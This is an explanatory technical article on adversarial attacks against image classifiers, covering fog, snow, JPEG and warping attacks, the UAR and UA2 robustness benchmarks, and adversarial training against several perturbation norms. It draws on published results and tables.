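The tests covered three networks that combine dummy classes with different forms of adversarial training, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack used 4,900 steps. The short version of DAWA used 100 steps, and the long version used 1,000 and also targeted specific classes.

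| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
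| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

DAWA surpassed AutoAttack's final result against the first network within three steps. AutoAttack's extra computation helped little because its component attacks all targeted the wrong condition.

The new figures suggest that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is still there, although the defence's inventors had presented their method as a way to escape it. The PGD-trained network correctly classifies 88.81% of clean images but only 29.52% of attacked ones, well below the 40% or more that Tramèr and colleagues give for ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18, the same type of network. MART has the lowest clean accuracy of the three on CIFAR-10 and the highest accuracy under attack.

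Dummy classes don't strictly require a new attack. A tester could replace each pair of logits with the larger of the two, which gives an ordinary K-class classifier with the same answers. The standard margin loss on those K scores is exactly the condition that Yu and colleagues start from.

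## How the fog attack and its relatives work

Adversarial training with PGD teaches a classifier to resist small changes to an image's pixels. Fog, snow and warping change many pixels by large amounts but usually leave the subject recognisable. The fog attack tests whether a model trained only against small pixel changes can also withstand visible fog when an attacker picks a damaging pattern for each image.

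*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* introduced the fog attack in 2019, together with new attacks based on snow, striped noise and JPEG compression. The researchers intended them as unforeseen attacks, ones that the designer of a defence has not trained against. As an example of the problem, they cite advertisers who altered the pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A later version of the paper expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and chose eight, not including fog, as the core of its benchmark.

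### One recipe for visible distortions

Each attack uses a differentiable function A to draw a distortion on the image x:

x′ = A(x, δ).

Here δ stands for the latent parameters of the distortion, such as the shape of a fog bank or the brightness of each snowflake, and no longer for changes to individual pixels. The attacker has to

maximise L(A(x, δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and p is 2 or ∞, depending on the attack. PGD works on this problem as it does on pixels, except that the gradient now has to pass through A on its way from the pixels to the parameters, so A needs a usable slope. The 2019 version of the attacks is targeted, and lowers the cross-entropy for a randomly chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the correct one.

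Earlier attacks also went beyond Lp norms, but they were hard to use as general tests. Some generated images with a neural network, which can be unstable and makes the size of the change hard to limit. Others tried rotations and shifts by brute force. Still others used physical objects such as altered eyeglass frames, which work only against face recognition. The new attacks need no extra network and work on most image datasets, and most take little longer to run than PGD on pixels.

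These attacks depend on gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients would appear to resist them. The benchmark's rules therefore require defenders to let the attacker compute gradients.

### Drawing fog with the diamond-square algorithm

Random fog in computer graphics often comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which dates from 1982. The algorithm fills a square grid with numbers that represent the thickness of the fog, starting with the broad shape and adding finer and finer detail:

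1. Set the values at the corners.
2. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners, plus an offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of the nearest corners and centres, plus an offset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on squares half the size, with smaller offsets, until every pixel has a value.

Ordinary simulated fog is generated with random offsets in the diamond-square algorithm. According to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the fog attack optimises "parameters in the diamond-square algorithm". The paper does not list these parameters, but the offsets are the natural choice because they determine where the fog is thick or thin.

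A grid of three by three pixels needs only one round. Suppose both left corners are 0.3 and both right corners are 0.6. Their average is 0.45, and an offset of 0.15 brings the centre to 0.6. The top midpoint has neighbours of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.5, and an offset of 0.05 raises it to 0.55. With offsets of −0.05 on the right, 0 at the bottom and 0.05 on the left, the finished fog is:

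| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Bottom | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Raising the centre's offset by 0.03 thickens the fog by 0.03 at the centre and by 0.01 at each of the four midpoints, because each midpoint's average includes the centre as one of three values. Raising the top midpoint's offset changes only that pixel. In a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, which takes eight rounds, an offset from the first round changes the fog over a large area, while one from the last round affects at most a few pixels.

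### From a pixel back to an offset

The fog still has to go onto the picture, and the paper gives no formula for that step. The software package yamle contains readable code for ordinary random fog, adapted from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with random fog, blur, noise and other damage. That code blends the fog with the image as follows:

x′ = m·(x + c·F)/(m + c).

F is the thickness of the fog at a pixel, from 0 to 1, c is the overall strength of the fog, and m is the highest pixel value in the original image. The lightest setting for large images has c = 1.5. With m = 1 and F = 0.6, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.44 and a light pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.68. The difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24, so the scene looks washed out. The dark pixel changes by about 61/255, more than seven times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255.

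The fog attack may blend its fog differently, but any smooth formula lets the gradient through in the same way. In this one, each unit of fog raises the pixel value by m·c/(m + c), which is 0.6 in the example. If s is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel's value, the slope with respect to the centre's offset is

0.6·(s_centre + (s_top + s_right + s_bottom + s_left)/3).

Suppose s is 3 at the centre, −6 at the top, 0 on the right, and −3 at the bottom and on the left. The slope for the centre's offset is 0.6 × (3 − 4) = −0.6. Brightening the centre pixel alone would help the attacker, but PGD lowers the centre's offset because raising it would also thicken the fog at the midpoints, where it hurts the attack. The top midpoint's offset affects only one pixel, so its slope is 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6.

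The shrinking offsets keep the fog smooth. In yamle's code, the range of the random offsets falls to a quarter of its size in each round for the lightest fog, but only to about half for the heaviest, so heavy fog has more fine detail. An attack that follows a similar rule can move large banks of fog freely but has little control over single pixels. (The code also joins opposite edges of the grid and rescales the finished fog to run from 0 to 1. The small example leaves out both steps.)

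The two versions of the benchmark limit the attack in different ways. The 2019 version uses distortion sizes from 128 to 8,192 with the same range of latent parameters for all of them, so the distortion size presumably sets the thickness of the fog. The later version limits the parameters themselves to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in L∞ for low, medium and high distortion. On ImageNet, PGD takes 80 steps of 0.05.

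### Snow, Gabor noise, JPEG and elastic warping

**Snow** covers small, randomly placed parts of the picture with flakes. In the 2019 version, PGD adjusts the flakes' brightness and the direction they fall. The researchers made this differentiable by using an exponential distribution for the flakes' brightness. The flakes can fall at different angles, whereas the random snow in ImageNet-C falls at a single angle. The later version optimises only the brightness of each flake.

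**Gabor noise** consists of many small striped patches, each fading out from its centre. The 2019 attack optimises properties of the stripes, such as their orientation and bandwidth. The later attack starts from a mostly empty grid and optimises its few non-zero entries, which determine where the patches appear and how strong they are.

**JPEG** changes the compressed form of the image. JPEG compression divides an image into small patches and describes each one as a sum of wave patterns. For a patch of two pixels, 0.5 and 0.7, the description would be an average of 0.6 and a half-difference of 0.1. Raising the half-difference to 0.15 gives pixels of 0.45 and 0.75, so one change to the compressed form alters the whole patch. PGD adjusts the numbers that describe each patch within an L∞ limit, and the attack then converts them back to pixels. Compression also rounds these numbers, which would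 normally destroy the gradient, so the researchers used an earlier technique to make the rounding differentiable.

**Elastic warping** moves the contents of the picture without adding anything. The new value of pixel (i, j) is the original value at a nearby point, (i, j) + V(i, j), where V is a field of small shifts. If that point falls between pixels, the attack interpolates. With neighbouring pixels of 0.2 and 0.8, a shift of a quarter of a pixel from the first towards the second gives 0.35. The value changes with the shift at a rate equal to the difference between the neighbours, here 0.6. Shifting a patch of plain sky, where neighbouring pixels match, therefore does nothing, and the attack has to work on edges and textures.

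Elastic warping was the only one of the four attacks that already existed. The researchers adapted it to large images by smoothing the shifts with a Gaussian filter, so that neighbouring pixels move together. It was harder to optimise than the others. During adversarial training in the 2019 study, it needed 30 PGD steps, compared with 10 for the other attacks.

The table gives the later version's settings for fog and the eight core attacks on ImageNet at medium distortion. The limits have different units, so they do not show which attack is strongest.

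| Attack | What PGD adjusts | Limit | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Diamond-square parameters | 0.5 (L∞) | 80 |
| Snow | Brightness of each flake | 15 (L2) | 100 |
| Gabor | Grid behind the striped patches | 0.04 (L∞) | 100 |
| JPEG | Numbers in the compressed image | 3/255 (L∞) | 80 |
| Elastic | Field of shifts | 0.25 (L2) | 100 |
| Wood | Inputs to the waves that draw rings, like those in wood | 0.05 (L∞) | 80 |
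| Glitch | Colour shifts within horizontal bars of a greyed image | 0.05 (L∞) | 90 |
| Kaleidoscope | Colours of overlaid polygons and brightness of their borders | 0.1 (L∞) | 90 |
| Pixel | How strongly each block of the image blurs into one colour | 5 (L2) | 100 |

### What optimisation adds

Even with random parameters, a visible distortion lowers a classifier's accuracy somewhat, so a test has to separate this effect from that of optimising the parameters. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* compares random and optimised parameters on a standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Its average accuracy over the eight core attacks was 55.2% with random parameters and 1.6% with optimised ones.

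The table breaks this down by attack. The random results come from a sample of 1,000 images, on which the network's clean accuracy was 75.2%. The last column shows how often people labelled attacked images correctly.

| Attack | ResNet-50, random parameters | ResNet-50, optimised | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% | 93.4% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 0.3% | 92.6% |
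| Elastic | 62.8% | 4.4% | 92.0% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 0.4% | 80.2% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 6.3% | 91.4% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 0.0% | 93.0% |

The snow, JPEG and pixel attacks barely affect the network when their parameters are random, so nearly all their damage comes from the search. Kaleidoscope's randomly coloured polygons, by contrast, already reduce accuracy to 6.3%, so the search can add little further damage. Without kaleidoscope, the average accuracy under random distortions would be about 64%.

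The search also has to follow gradients. In a separate test, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left the model's accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. The paper doesn't name the model, but it was probably not the standard ResNet-50, since a single random distortion lowers ResNet-50's accuracy further than 1,000 tries lowered this model's.

Random search does badly because the attacks have so many parameters. Suppose there are 10,000, and moving any one of them to its limit raises or lowers the loss by 1, depending on the direction. The gradient gives the right direction for every parameter, so following it raises the loss by 10,000. When the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the loss typically changes by about √10,000, or 100. The best of 1,000 random tries raises it by about 320.

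Most of the damage is specific to the model under attack. A small vision transformer, which has a quite different design from a ResNet-50, kept 60.0% accuracy under distortions optimised against the ResNet-50. It kept 69.2% under random distortions, but only 6.5% when the attacker used the transformer's own gradients.

Optimising the distortions can reverse the ranking of two models. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained in L2 did worse than the standard one on random distortions, at 43.2% against 55.2%, but better on optimised ones, at 13.9% against 1.6%. Results on the random versions correlated with results on ImageNet-C, while model rankings on the optimised versions were closer to those under Lp attacks.

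### Whether people can still label the images

Lp attacks keep the change to an image small so that its correct label still applies, but the fog attack and its relatives are visible by design and could hide the subject of a picture. The researchers therefore asked people to label attacked images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, four raters either chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, and the researchers used the majority answer.

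Raters labelled 95.4% of clean images correctly and, on average, 91.2% of attacked ones. The eight figures in the table above average slightly less, 90.8%. Raters had fewer labels to choose from than the network's 1,000, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable with the network's. Still, the attacks lowered raters' accuracy by about four percentage points, while removing nearly all of the network's.

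The case is weakest for the glitch attack, where people got 80.2% right and marked 16.0% of the images as corrupted or ambiguous. Part of the network's error rate under this attack may therefore come from images that are no longer fair tests.

The study covered the eight core attacks at medium distortion and did not include fog. The 2019 version offers only indirect evidence about fog. Its researchers raised each attack's distortion size until either a model trained against the attack fell below 25% accuracy or the images began to confuse people. For fog, the best such model still had 64.7% accuracy at the largest size, 8,192, so the researchers probably stopped there because the images had begun to confuse people. If so, errors at that size are weaker evidence against a model than errors in lighter fog.

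### Learning to generate fog for a steering model

The fog attack runs a new search for every image. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, instead trained one neural network to add harmful fog to any road scene. They attacked two models that predict a steering angle from an image of the road. These models output a number instead of a class, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted angle by at least θ even though a person would steer the same way with or without the fog.

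They started with CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate between two collections of pictures, here sunny roads and foggy ones, without needing matched photographs of the same place. One network adds fog and the other removes it, and training requires that doing both returns roughly the original picture. They then added a term that rewards steering errors:

total loss = (1 − α)·(CycleGAN loss) + α·(θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|).

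N is the steering model, φ is the network that adds fog, and |N(φ(x)) − N(x)| is the change in the predicted angle. The experiments used α = 0.2 and θ = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A larger α gave the steering error more weight and spoiled the images.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that θ also affected image quality, which was much worse at θ = 0 than at 0.5. But θ is a constant in the formula as written, so it has no effect on the gradient. Either their code stopped rewarding errors beyond θ, as the margin loss does, or the difference came from chance. An average change well above θ fits the formula as written, which has no term to stop the training at 0.5.

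To measure what the extra term added, the researchers compared the steering angles that each model predicted for ordinary CycleGAN fog and for the adversarial version. The predictions differed by an average of 1.09 radians (62 degrees) for the AutoPilot model and 0.76 radians (44 degrees) for the model from the company Comma AI. These figures don't measure how far either prediction was from the correct steering angle.

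Retraining on the adversarial fog cut the average deviation on foggy test images from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.2 radians for the Comma AI model. But the test fog came from the same generator as the training fog. A new generator trained against the retrained models might have found fog that still misled them.

The fog looked fairly convincing. Ten people who had not seen the original pictures judged its realism, using photographs of real fog around Zurich for comparison, and on average about 48% of them found it realistic enough. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per image. However, nothing explicitly limits how much fog it adds, and it learns changes that work on average, so it may miss the most damaging fog for a particular scene.

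### FogFool and satellite images

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, went back to a separate search for each image. Their attack, FogFool, adds fog to satellite and aerial photographs. It starts with Perlin noise, which places a grid over the picture, gives each grid point a random direction, and blends the influence of the four nearest points smoothly at every pixel. FogFool adds up six layers of this noise, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before:

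fog(x, y) = f(x, y) + ½·f(2x, 2y) + ¼·f(4x, 4y) + … + (1/32)·f(32x, 32y).

The result is a fog mask C. FogFool blends it with white to make a fog layer F, then blends that layer with the image:

F = 0.8·C + 0.2

x′ = 0.6·F + 0.4·x.

Only 40% of each final pixel value comes from the original photograph. Zhuang and colleagues chose this fog strength because most of the networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy when the fog was not optimised.

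The search then adjusts the mask's value at every pixel without changing the Perlin noise settings. In each of 20 rounds, it moves every mask value by 1/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, with momentum from earlier rounds. It also smooths the mask with a Gaussian filter each round to keep it looking like fog. One of the nineteen attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* also uses layers of Perlin noise, but it optimises the directions at the grid points, so every result is still Perlin noise.

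This difference makes FogFool more like an ordinary pixel attack than its name suggests. Changing C by 1/255 changes the final pixel by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of that amount, so over 20 rounds the search can shift a pixel by at most 9.6/255 from its value under the same fog, equally smoothed. This limit is close to the standard L∞ budget of 8/255. The large visible change comes from the starting fog, and the search adds a small, smooth perturbation.

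With white-box access, this fooled eight ordinary networks almost every time. The table gives average success rates for untargeted attacks on two datasets: UC Merced, with 21 types of land use, and NWPU-RESISC45, with 44 of its 45 types of scene. Zhuang and colleagues left out "cloud" because fog could make that label correct. For the transfer results, they built the examples on three networks and tested them on five others.

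| Test | Attack | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | FogFool | 96.79% | 99.96% |
| White-box | PGD | 99.77% | 99.97% |
| Transfer | FogFool | 51.58% | 83.74% |
| Transfer | Best of seven pixel attacks | 50.60% | 76.25% |

FogFool was no stronger than PGD when the attacker had access to the model, and its advantage in transferring to other models was clear on only one dataset. Zhuang and colleagues attribute that advantage to the fog's smoothness, which they think disturbs features that different networks share. The comparison is uneven, though, because FogFool has no pixel budget and covers the whole image with fog before the search begins.

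FogFool also still worked after some attempts to clean the images. On UC Merced, after total variation minimisation, which rebuilds an image with less fine detail, its success rate against DenseNet121 was 68.3%, compared with 23.8% for PGD. This result is plausible because smoothing removes fine noise more easily than broad patches of fog. However, the comparison did not include unoptimised fog, so some of the errors may come from the combined damage of fog and cleaning. FogFool's lead was much smaller after JPEG compression. Against a ResNet-50, it succeeded on 30.1% of images and AutoAttack on 28.1%.

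None of the eight networks had adversarial training. Training against small pixel changes might protect a model better from FogFool than from the original fog attack, because FogFool's search makes only small changes on top of the fog. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this.

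## Testing adversarially trained models on unfamiliar distortions

Adversarial training prepares a model for one kind of attack, but an attacker can use another. The 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* measured how much of the protection carries over to fog, snow and other distortions absent from the model's training. Raw accuracy is hard to interpret in such a test. For example, 40% accuracy in heavy adversarial fog could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how hard the fog is to resist.

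### A score relative to a prepared model

The researchers therefore compared each model with one that had trained on the attack in question. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), covers six distortion sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under attack A at the six sizes) / (sum of the reference accuracies at those sizes).

The reference accuracy at each distortion size is the best the researchers achieved by adversarially training a ResNet-50 against attack A. They let the distortion size in training differ from the size in testing, since that sometimes worked better. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one whose designer knew the attack in advance.

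The table gives the reference accuracies for fog, with made-up results for a model under test.

| Fog size | 128 | 256 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 449.6 |
| Model under test | 50% | 25% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 90 |

The model's UAR for fog is 100 × 90/449.6, or 20. The same accuracies would give a UAR of 25 for the JPEG attack, whose reference accuracies add up to only 356.2. Fog has the highest total of the eight attacks in the study because networks trained on fog stay fairly accurate even when it is thickest. A network that hasn't trained on fog therefore gets a lower UAR for fog than it would for any other attack with the same accuracies.

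Dividing one sum by the other keeps the score stable. At the largest JPEG size, even the reference network gets only 1.1% right. If UAR averaged six separate ratios, a model with 2.2% accuracy at that size would score 200 there, adding 33 points to its overall score. In the actual formula, the extra 1.1 points of accuracy add about 0.3.

The mUAR score averages the UAR for L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. It leaves out L∞ and L2 because most defences train on them. The researchers published all the reference accuracies, so a tester can score a new model by running the attacks, without training anything.

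### Choosing the six sizes

Distortions so mild that every model copes, or so strong that every model fails, are of little use for testing a defence. The researchers therefore set the smallest size for each attack at a point where adversarial training still kept accuracy within three percentage points of the 87% that an ordinary network reaches on clean images. They set the largest where the trained network mostly failed or people became confused. Between these limits they doubled the size repeatedly, then picked the six sizes whose reference accuracies came closest to those for L∞. For Gabor noise, they chose six of ten sizes. Fog could not match the L∞ reference accuracies at the top of the range, where these fall to 40.1% and 12.9%.

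With too narrow a range, a test can get the ranking of two models backwards. Suppose that two models face the elastic attack, with these accuracies from the smallest size to the largest:

- Model A: 80, 76, 60, 20, 5 and 1.
- Model B: 70, 68, 66, 60, 45 and 20.

On the two smallest sizes alone, model A would score 92 and model B 82. Over all six, model A scores 60 and model B still scores 82. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a network trained against L2 changes, which seemed to resist elastic warping well at small sizes but whose accuracy collapsed at larger ones.

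### Forty-eight models and eight attacks

For the main experiment, the researchers adversarially trained 48 models and tested them with eight attacks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. The attacks ran for 200 steps. Repeating the tests with 50 steps changed the results only slightly, so using more than 200 steps would probably not have changed them much.

The table shows the main results, with sizes on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. An L2 size of 2,400, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, changes each value by only about 6.

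| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for L∞ | UAR for L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞ (8) and L2 (2,400) | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
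| L∞ (16) and L2 (4,800) | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training improves robustness to unfamiliar attacks, since even modest L∞ training triples mUAR. But this benefit peaks at a small training budget. As the L∞ budget rises from 4 to 16, the L∞ score climbs from 72.1 to 89.1 while mUAR falls from 42.3 to 37.5. A tester who used only L∞ attacks would conclude that the network was still becoming more robust. OpenAI's announcement of the study gives an example in which stronger L∞ training first raises robustness to L1 attacks and then lowers it.

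L2 training works better than L∞ training. The network trained on L2 at ε = 1,200 has almost the same L∞ score as the one trained on L∞ at ε = 4, but its mUAR is 4.5 points higher. Part of this lead may come from the L1 attack, which is included in the average and is similar to L2. However, L2 training also improved robustness to elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, which have little in common with L2 attacks. It substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog. An mUAR of 50.7 is still far below the scores of models trained on the attack they were tested against, which were over 80 and often over 90.

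Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together barely helped. It raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9, but took twice the computation and lowered clean accuracy by eight points.

Some methods improved mUAR without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

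### The 2023 benchmark

The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* replaces mUAR with Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), the average accuracy over its eight core attacks, each at one medium distortion size. This version covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Defenders may tune their methods on the eleven other attacks, including fog.

UA2 is easier to compute than mUAR, but it has no reference accuracies, so a low result against one attack could mean that the model is weak or that no known model could do better. The two scores aren't comparable, and a method can do relatively well on one but poorly on the other. AugMix, the best of the non-adversarial methods on mUAR, raises a ResNet-50's UA2 only from 1.6% to 3.5%. This is probably because mUAR includes mild distortions, on which random augmentation helps most.

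The table gives UA2 for several models, along with their accuracy under the JPEG and kaleidoscope attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞ at 4/255 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training (ε = 5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
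| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

L2 training again beats L∞ training, and the researchers recommend it as the baseline for new defences. But its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%.

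DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, has the highest score despite having no adversarial training. Its lead comes from the kaleidoscope attack, whose coloured polygons do most of their damage even with random settings. On the other seven attacks, it averages 25.1%, below the adversarially trained ViT-base at 28.3%. Its score may also be too high, because the benchmark relies on ordinary PGD, whereas AutoAttack reduces DINOv2's accuracy under small L∞ changes to zero.

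Ordinary progress in computer vision seems to have improved robustness to unfamiliar distortions. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no resistance to L∞ attacks, but it handles these distortions better than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Within the ConvNeXt-V2 family, larger networks were more robust to each of the eight attacks, with diminishing returns.

The researchers also looked for training methods that do better than plain Lp training. On CIFAR-10, they tested a noise generator, a network that learns which perturbations to train on so that the classifier resists several norms at once. It reached a UA2 of 51.1%. The main text compares this with 21.4%, the score of an L2-trained network described as the best Lp baseline. But an L∞-trained network in the same comparison scored 39.8%, so the gain is about 11 points instead of 30. Elsewhere in the paper, an L2-trained network with a smaller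 budget scores 45.8%, which would reduce the gain to about 5 points.

Other methods came close to the noise generator. Adding PixMix, an augmentation that mixes training images with other pictures, raised the score of L∞ training at 8/255 from 41.4% to 47.4% and improved clean accuracy. With a generated dataset a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10, the choice of norm made little difference, with L2 training reaching 51.2% and L∞ training 51.5%.

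### Training against several norms

A defender who knows several likely attacks can train against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two ways to do this. For each training image, they built one adversarial example per attack. The "max" strategy trains only on the example with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. The computation required by both strategies grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

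The results were judged by union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the set. As *S2O* (2026) notes, this can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. It can be far lower. If a model has 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some tasks, robustness to one norm rules out robustness to another. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which is usually +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and many weak features that are almost entirely noise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 for the positive class and −0.03 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. For a positive input, their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class about 99.9% of the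 time.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature and change their typical sum from 300 to −300, but can barely change the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2. A classifier can resist the L∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by relying on the weak ones.

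No classifier can resist both the L∞ and L1 attacks. Suppose the L∞ attacker shifts the weak features of a positive input and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a negative one. Both inputs now have a strong feature typical of the positive class and weak features typical of the negative class. They are indistinguishable, so any label the classifier assigns to them is wrong for one. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, no better than giving every input the same label.

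Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such a proof doesn't make the trade-off inevitable for real images, which are much more complicated. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the trade-off was present but moderate. Networks trained separately for each type of change kept 71.0% accuracy against L∞ changes of 4/255 and 66.2% against L1 changes of 2,000/255, so without a trade-off a single network could have kept 66.2% against both. Networks trained with the max and avg strategies kept 61.1% and 59.4% against both, while one trained only on L∞ changes kept 16.4%.

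Joint training can also fail for reasons unrelated to any trade-off. In the 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a network trained on L1 alone scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. A network with the same architecture, trained on both attacks with the same L1 budget, scored 62 and 44. The L1-trained network did better against both attacks, so joint training must have failed to find a better solution that existed.

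### When adversarial training masks gradients

Tramèr and Boneh got a much worse result on MNIST, where networks trained on L∞, L1 and L2 perturbations together kept only about 50% accuracy against all three. This was partly because gradient masking arose during training.

Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, with a value of 0. A network trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 learns filters that zero out any pixel value below about 0.3, so changing black pixels within that budget has no effect. But an L2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels completely white, and an L1 budget of 10 is enough for ten. The network is vulnerable to such changes, yet PGD can't find them because the filter's gradient is zero until a pixel passes the threshold. Attacks that use only the model's outputs, and so need no gradient, broke the network.

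When Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms, the networks learned the same filters. The L1 and L2 attacks used in training failed against these filters, so the training loss fell without the networks becoming robust to L1 or L2 perturbations. Training on L1 or L2 alone seemed to give real robustness, even though the training loss was higher. Adversarial training with a strong gradient attack can therefore make a network look robust when it isn't, just as defences that hide their gradients by design do.

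L1 attacks can also be slow, because the steepest L1 step changes only the input value with the largest gradient, so a hundred steps alter at most a hundred values. Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack, SLIDE, changes a chosen fraction of the values with the largest gradients at each step, which made it fast enough for adversarial training.

A network that resists two attacks separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh divided the allowed perturbation between two attacks, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed L∞ change. This cut the accuracy of networks trained on both attacks from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Combining L∞ with L1 on CIFAR-10 only reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear model, combining two norm-bounded attacks is no more effective than using the stronger one alone, because the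 combined effect is a weighted average of the two full attacks' effects. Networks are close to linear over short distances, so this nearly holds for them too.

### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender could instead train on one broad set of changes that contains many specific attacks. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) limited the attacker by how different two images look, using a distance called LPIPS. They computed it by running both images through a neural network, rescaling the outputs of its inner layers, and taking the straight-line distance between the two sets of outputs. When people judged whether pairs of images looked the same, LPIPS based on the network AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how often they noticed a change.

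Their strongest attack adapts the Carlini and Wagner method. It has to

maximise (margin by which a wrong class leads) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero as long as the image stays within the perceptual budget, and the attack adjusts λ much as Carlini and Wagner adjust c. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under four attacks that the perceptual method did not use in training. The "all four" rows are for models trained on those same attacks.

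| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| All four, one at random each time | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, maximum loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
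| Perceptual, distance from the classifier itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
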